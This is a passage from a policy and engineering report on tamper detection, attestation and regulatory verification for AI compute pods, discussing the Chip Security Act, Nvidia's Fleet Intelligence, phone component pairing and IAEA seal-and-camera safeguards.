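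If the verifier checks once a day, it will detect the tampering within a day, and the owner can't restore the key by repairing the hole. The battery-free envelope doesn't need a controller to erase the key, because the damaged envelope produces a different key at the next start.

The controller has to erase the key before the attacker can reach it. Staat and colleagues' laboratory instrument took 250 milliseconds per measurement and averaged ten of them, so a complete reading could take about 2.5 seconds. With the cheap chips, it would take about 7 seconds. They didn't optimise for speed, and a finished product should be faster.

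Current GPUs usually store their identity keys permanently in the silicon, where an added enclosure can't erase them, so the verifier would have to require signatures from both the GPU and the enclosure's controller. After a breach, the GPUs could still sign, but the verifier would reject the pod because the controller's signature was missing.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also choose random settings for the reflecting panel, ask the pod for the resulting radio measurement and compare it with one recorded when the pod was new. This would give the verifier direct evidence about the inside of the case. They leave the question of whether an attacker could predict the measurements to future research.

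These sensors don't help if an owner takes over a chip through its firmware without opening anything. A key that the owner copied before the sensors were active also remains valid, so the inspector has to be present when the controller generates the key.

### Reporting, erasing and disabling

A tamper alarm could lead to a report, the loss of a key or the loss of the chips.

| Response | What the verifier receives | What the owner can still do | Cost of a false alarm |
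|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report | A warning, or a missing message | Use the pod | An inquiry |
| Key erasure | A failed attestation | Use the pod until its operating licence expires | A visit and a new key |
| Permanent disablement | No valid reply | Nothing, if it works | New chips |

Reporting is the least drastic option. To make reports harder to suppress, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send the verifier frequent "all OK" signals, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. These signals are similar to the heartbeats that devices in a group send one another.

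Key erasure is unpopular with people who store valuable secrets. bunnie:studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* warns that a false trigger could wipe out millions of dollars of cryptocurrency. An attestation key is easier to replace, because an inspector can check the pod and enrol a new key. The owner's models and data should have separate keys with backups, so that a faulty sensor can't destroy them.

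Of these responses, only permanent disablement directly deprives the owner of the chips. The fuses mentioned in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would have to be designed into the chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider applying a damaging voltage, which would be easier to add to existing hardware.

In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, a hardware developer named Mehmet described tests of physical destruction with small explosive charges. He called the method reliable, but three of the eight set-ups failed or had an unclear result. Owners would also need permits, safety training and containment, which are demanding requirements for a data centre where technicians replace broken parts.

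*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which checks the chip's operating licence. Without a new licence, the chip would stop working even if every tamper sensor had failed. An attacker would have to defeat a very large number of blocks to keep it running, so the design's strength depends on how many could be disabled at once.

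### A hundred false alarms a year

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 pods, and each has one false alarm every ten years on average. The regulator would see about 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. By chance alone, about one week in 22 would have five or more.

If each alarm permanently disabled a pod of 72 GPUs, false alarms would disable 7,200 GPUs a year and about 39 percent of pods within five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that this kind of system could acceptably raise costs by 1 to 2 percent, or perhaps 5 percent if regulations required it. Keeping losses to 2 percent of pods over five years would require reducing the false-alarm rate to one per pod every 250 years. Manufacturers would need about 750 pod-years without a false alarm to demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence.

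Key erasure would be tolerable at the original rate. If it took a week to reach a pod, examine it and enrol a new key, about two of the 1,000 pods would be out of service at any time. If each visit took two inspectors three days, including travel, 100 visits a year would take 600 working days, or roughly three full-time jobs.

Most alarms would be false even with a good sensor. If owners attacked one of the 1,000 pods each year and the sensor detected 90 percent of attacks, there would be about 111 false alarms for every real one. A regulator therefore couldn't treat an alarm as proof of cheating. It also couldn't ignore alarms, because an owner might tamper with ten pods and blame faulty sensors. Ten extra alarms would be hard to distinguish from normal variation among 1,000 pods, but they would stand out if they all came from one owner with 50 pods, who would normally have about five false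 alarms a year.

Requiring two different sensors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each had one false alarm a year and these were unrelated, both would go off within a minute only about once in 260,000 years. In practice, an earthquake or a power fault could trigger both. The pair would miss more attacks than either sensor alone, since two independent sensors that each detect 90 percent would agree on only 81 percent. Petrie and Aarne prefer a network of sensors in which any one can trigger the response. This prevents an attacker from avoiding detection by disabling a single sensor, but the sensors' false-alarm rates are added together.

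A regulator could use both approaches. Any one sensor could trigger a report, and two together could erase the key. The regulator could wait to introduce permanent disablement until manufacturers had years of data from working pods.

### Seals and inspections

Seals need no battery and don't erase anything. A simple example is a sticker over a screw that shows whether someone has opened a product. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

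Inspectors could instead use the 100 visits a year that false alarms would require to check pods chosen at random. If an owner had opened 10 of the 1,000 pods, inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. If they recognised a damaged seal only half the time, their chance of catching the owner would fall to about 40 percent. If the owner had opened 100 pods, the chance of catching at least one would be more than 99 percent in either case. Seals therefore work better against an owner who needs to open many pods than against one who wants to extract a single key.

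MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes protecting the building as well as the machines, with guards, cameras, fences, cheap enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster, though this estimate comes from a three-week study rather than a test. The design aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, thousands of times less than the 13 megabits per second that hidden training would need in the earlier example. A pod might therefore need only some of these defences.

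Seals and signed reports should be enough for a minimally adversarial owner, because such an owner has more to lose from discovery than to gain from a few extra connections. A covert adversary will pay for a careful attack but wants every pod to keep passing its checks, so key erasure is a better choice, together with random inspections and operating licences that depend on attestation.

An open adversary doesn't care about failed attestations, so it loses the use of the chips only if they are disabled or their licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved challenge. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The cost of opening each enclosure therefore matters, because the owner would have to open at least one in every pod. The earlier estimate of $14 million for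 a cluster of 100,000 chips assumed $10,000 per pod. At an illustrative $1 million per pod, the total would be about $1.4 billion.

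## Industry, legislative and field records: what has been tried and what the parties say

No government has yet required fixed-set pods, so there are no records of owners tampering with them or of regulators detecting it. The closest evidence is expert opinion, a US bill on chip smuggling and the arguments over it, and experience with other equipment that owners had reasons to alter.

### What experts have judged feasible

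Participants in the August 2024 workshop behind the report by O'Gara and colleagues considered fixed sets a serious design option but left open how to attest a pod remotely. People who break and repair chips for a living are well placed to choose what engineers should build first. But a workshop can't measure how often a sensor misses an attack, and there was no pod for participants to try to open.

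Agreement among the published reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few people wrote many of them. Kulp helped lead both RAND's paper on fixed sets and the workshop report. Petrie and Immler, whose designs appear above, also contributed to the workshop report.

The forecasts are also hard to check. CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years from when firms start working on it seriously, so nobody can test the estimate until that work begins.

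### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to check that the chips haven't gone to a forbidden country, such as China. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, names Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, as its lead sponsor in the House and Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. They introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

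Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the idea for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators released their version of the bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that this version includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

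None of this was law on 9 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill that day, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the Act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. If all ten only inspected pods, at six working days per visit, they could make about 330 visits a year. That would be enough to investigate false alarms from 1,000 pods at the rate assumed earlier, but nobody would be left to do the work the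 estimate covers.

### Location checks

Huizenga drafted one version of the Act as an amendment in late June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out how it would work, although negotiators may have changed the wording since. If Congress passed this version in December 2026, the timetable would be:

1. The Commerce Department starts studying possible "chip security mechanisms" at once and reports to Congress within 210 days, by about July 2027.
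2. It proposes rules within 270 days, by about September 2027.
3. Within a year, it issues a final rule requiring a mechanism for chips that companies export or transfer abroad.
4. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed. It may require them up to two years after completing an assessment, so the first could arrive as late as December 2030.

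The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The amendment names three, and lets the department accept others:

| Mechanism | What it could establish | What it could miss in a pod |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The chips are there on the day | Changes between visits, and wiring if inspectors only count chips |
| Periodic declarations by a trusted company | The company has accounted for all the chips | Anything the company doesn't check |
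| Timed signals to a server at a known location | The chip is in roughly the right region | New cables in the same building |

The declarations, which the amendment calls "attestations", are statements by a company that it still controls the chips. They need not involve a signed report from any device.

All three mechanisms address where a chip is and who has it. An owner who joined two pods in an approved data centre would pass a location check, because every chip would still be in the right place. The Act could still help a pod regulator indirectly, because the Commerce Department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help governments verify a future treaty. A membership list would be more useful if the regulator could look up when each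 chip entered the country and who had owned it.

Rehman also objects that the inspections are "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors will arrive can prepare, so some visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training and describes the essay as lightly researched, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

*Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes recent allegations that smuggling defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse to hide where the real ones had gone. An inspector who only counts servers might accept the dummies. Requiring signed reports from the chips would expose them, unless the owner relayed the requests to the real chips.

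### Tampering and limits on function

Rehman quotes the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 as requiring a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell the Bureau when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" this duty but doesn't have to. Both versions define tampering to cover attempts to disable or deceive a security mechanism, and both give companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

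Neither version requires a report when only a pod's links have changed. The reporting duty covers chips that may have gone to a forbidden country, and a pod can be recabled without being moved. A rule for pods would need its own definition of an unauthorised configuration, such as one with any link that is not on the membership list.

The later assessments could produce more useful evidence. The Commerce Department would have to examine methods of preventing tampering, estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale, and consider whether the methods slow the chip or add vulnerabilities. An official cost estimate, ideally based on real attempts by hired attackers, could replace the illustrative $10,000 per chip used earlier.

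The amendment states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch (which lets someone turn a device off remotely) or geofencing (which stops it from working outside a permitted area). The Act also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

A fixed-set pod is designed to hinder capability, and an expiring operating licence would hinder it even more. The Act therefore doesn't order the government to require either, but it doesn't forbid them. Another clause preserves the department's existing powers over exports, which the Bureau could use to offer pod exporters easier terms.

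The amendment requires the department's reports to include any recommendations for letting companies export more freely if their chips have security mechanisms. Such a policy would resemble the exemption that the Bureau suggested in 2023.

Two exclusions would cause problems for a pod. The amendment's definition of a covered chip excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. In a server with eight GPUs and four switches, this could exclude the switch chips, which report half of the entries the acceptance rule compares. The server as a whole might still count as a covered product. The Act's requirements would also not apply to chips in the United States, so other countries would need a different law to verify American pods under an international agreement.

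### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer said the group's members opposed smuggling but could not support blanket requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing such features into law could damage trust in American chips.

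CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and other industry groups made a similar argument in a joint letter. They asked Congress to have experts from industry and NIST, the US standards institute, evaluate the technology before requiring it.

Foster gave a different account in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that the company could implement the Act's tracking measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

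Foster co-leads the bill and has an interest in making it sound easy, so the claim is fairly weak evidence. It is plausible, though, because a chip that can sign a report can also answer a timed signal. It also doesn't directly contradict the association, which objected to mandatory on-chip mechanisms about three weeks before the committee approved its amended text. The June version would accept audits and company declarations, which require no new chip features.

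Some companies support the Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. A seller of fixed-set pods could make the same argument if the government offered faster approval in return for verification.

This dispute is entirely about location. Even if Foster's account is exact, Nvidia said only that it could roughly locate a chip. A pod also needs protection against relay and substitution, which was still an open problem in June 2026.

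Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence that is verified before the chip can connect. This is much closer to a pod scheme than the Chip Security Act is. If the licence also listed the devices a chip could connect to, it could be used to enforce a membership list.

### Fleet Intelligence

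In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centre operators monitor their GPUs. It is optional, and customers install it themselves. A program on each machine sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can follow power use, workload, errors and the condition of the connections between GPUs. Nvidia says these readings travel only one way, so the software can't change how a GPU works.

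The software can also indicate which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

With the attestation that Nertney and Gilson described, a customer could get signed evidence of a GPU's identity and firmware along with the ordinary readings. The configuration that the software reports is mainly settings, which can be used, for example, to find a machine that runs a different driver from the others. Nvidia's announcement doesn't describe a signed map of which devices connect to which, or a comparison with an authorised list.

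This software is a sensible way for an operator with thousands of GPUs to find faults. A pod's regulator would struggle to rely on it because the owner decides which machines to enrol. If the owner of a pod of eight GPUs attached a ninth and never installed the software on its machine, the dashboard would still list eight. A regulator could make enrolment a condition of the operating licence, but the software would no longer be voluntary, and customers might trust it less.

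### Kill switches and back doors

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that any hidden way to control a chip is a vulnerability that criminals and hostile governments will eventually find, and that a flaw built into hardware is hard to remove. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials recover its keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan.

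Reber also rejected a comparison with the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Those are optional software, he wrote, and the phone's owner controls them.

A few days earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It told the company to explain possible back doors and provide documents. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and statements by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

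Beijing also has commercial objections. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its criticism of the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. Customers who don't share Beijing's views may also have doubts. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government requirement would create an impression of US control and raise questions about privacy.

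Supporters reply that reporting a location is not the same as turning a chip off, and Huizenga's text does not order a kill switch. The text also directs the Commerce Department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms, and to find flexible ways to apply the rules in countries that restrict data leaving their territory. In a statement published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, the sponsors conceded that no tool is foolproof but argued that smugglers' methods of concealment call for more modern enforcement.

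The flexHEG proposals for open-source designs and jointly signed updates address the complaint about secrecy well, but they address Reber's broader point less fully because reviewers can still miss a flaw in a public mechanism.

How much the objection matters depends on how a pod enforces its rules. A fixed set that the factory locks permanently needs no remote commands, so a foreign government could not use the membership list to turn it off. An issuer of expiring licences does have something close to a kill switch, because it can refuse to renew them. But a regulator that gave up licences to reassure buyers would lose most of its leverage over a dishonest owner.

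Shared control could reduce the problem. If three governments each held a signing key and any two could renew a licence, no single government could shut down another's pods. But two of them could do so together, so a country that expected to be in the minority would have reason to reject the arrangement.

### Reworked graphics cards

The conversion of consumer graphics cards in China is an example of owners rebuilding AI hardware to get around limits on its use. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card powerful enough for AI work, but its bulky cooler makes it hard to fit many in a server. In October 2023 the US government announced rules restricting its export to China. The next month, the trade press reported that Chinese workshops were moving the GPU chips and memory from these cards to new boards with slimmer coolers suitable for servers. Versions with twice the original memory later went on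 sale.

The protection was mostly commercial and legal. Nvidia made the cards awkward to use in data centres, and export rules limited who could buy them. No remote party checked whether a chip was still on its original board.

People found out because the trade was large and public. Photographs of the workshops appeared online, sellers advertised the finished cards, and stripped boards and coolers turned up on the second-hand market. Some repairers opened faulty RTX 4090s and found the main chip and memory missing.

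Large-scale rebuilding needs workers, suppliers and somewhere to dispose of the leftovers, all of which leave traces that a verifier could learn from. Converting 1,000 pods would leave similar traces. A government that converted ten of its own pods would not need to advertise or sell anything, so a verifier should not expect to detect the conversion from sales of second-hand parts.

The case also illustrates why a pod should not rely on the GPU's identity alone. A key inside the silicon moves with the chip to a new board, and the signature stays valid unless component pairing ties the chip to its original board. The cards also differ from a pod because each RTX 4090 was a separate product that did not belong to an authorised group.

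### Paired parts in phones

Apple has used component pairing in millions of iPhones. In phones with a fingerprint reader in the home button, the factory paired the reader with the phone's security processor. This protected the owner's fingerprint data and made it harder to unlock a stolen phone by installing a malicious reader.

The checks detected changed parts but could not distinguish an attack from a repair. After independent shops replaced the home buttons on some customers' phones, a software update made the phones unusable and displayed "Error 53". Apple apologised in February 2016 and released an update that restored the phones, although the replacement fingerprint readers still didn't work. In 2018 an Australian court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for telling customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because someone else had repaired their device.

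Apple later used milder responses for some parts. If a newer iPhone can't verify a replacement battery, it shows a warning and hides information about the battery's health, but the phone keeps working. In 2024, Oregon passed a law that restricts the use of parts pairing to block independent repairs of consumer electronics.

When a pod fails a pairing check, it should first report the failure. Apple could undo its mistake with an update, but a blown fuse is permanent. The regulator also needs a repair approval process in place before the first chip fails, or it will penalise honest owners first.

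The comparison is weaker for security. An iPhone's owner usually wants the phone to reject a malicious part, while a pod's owner may have installed it. Apple's check also involves only a few parts inside one case. In a pod of 72 GPUs, a replacement has to authenticate to many other devices, and a remote verifier has to learn of the change.

### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience checking that governments haven't altered something in their own buildings. Its inspectors count and measure nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, then put seals on containers and install cameras in important areas. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", which means that inspectors don't have to measure the material again if they can show that nobody has disturbed it.

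An inspector may discover a change by finding that a seal is broken or doesn't match the record the agency made before using it. Some electronic seals record when someone opens them, and some seals and cameras send data to the agency remotely. When there is an unexplained gap, inspectors can return and measure the material again.

The IAEA also sets its deadlines according to how quickly a country could misuse the material. It aims to detect the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb within about a month if the plutonium is ready to use, and within about three months if it is still in spent fuel. A pod regulator could similarly base its deadlines on how long an owner would need to join enough pods for a large training run. That time would change more often than it does for plutonium, because training methods keep improving.

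In December 2002 North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. The IAEA knew at once that something had changed. That warned other governments, but it didn't stop North Korea from extracting plutonium from the fuel, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If an openly hostile government broke the seals on its compute pods, other governments would likewise get only a warning.

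Iran is a closer comparison because the gap in monitoring involved equipment. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from some cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. Some had monitored workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still measure declared stocks of uranium, but the agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and could not restore it.

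After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could count a pod's chips, examine its cables and request fresh signatures, but these checks would not show what the pod had trained during the gap or whether it had exchanged updates with other pods. Unlike plutonium, which is missing from its container once removed, a model's updates can be copied elsewhere while the owner keeps the originals.

Nuclear safeguards are also easier to run because a container of spent fuel can stay sealed for years. A pod needs regular repairs, and each repair creates a planned gap in continuity of knowledge.
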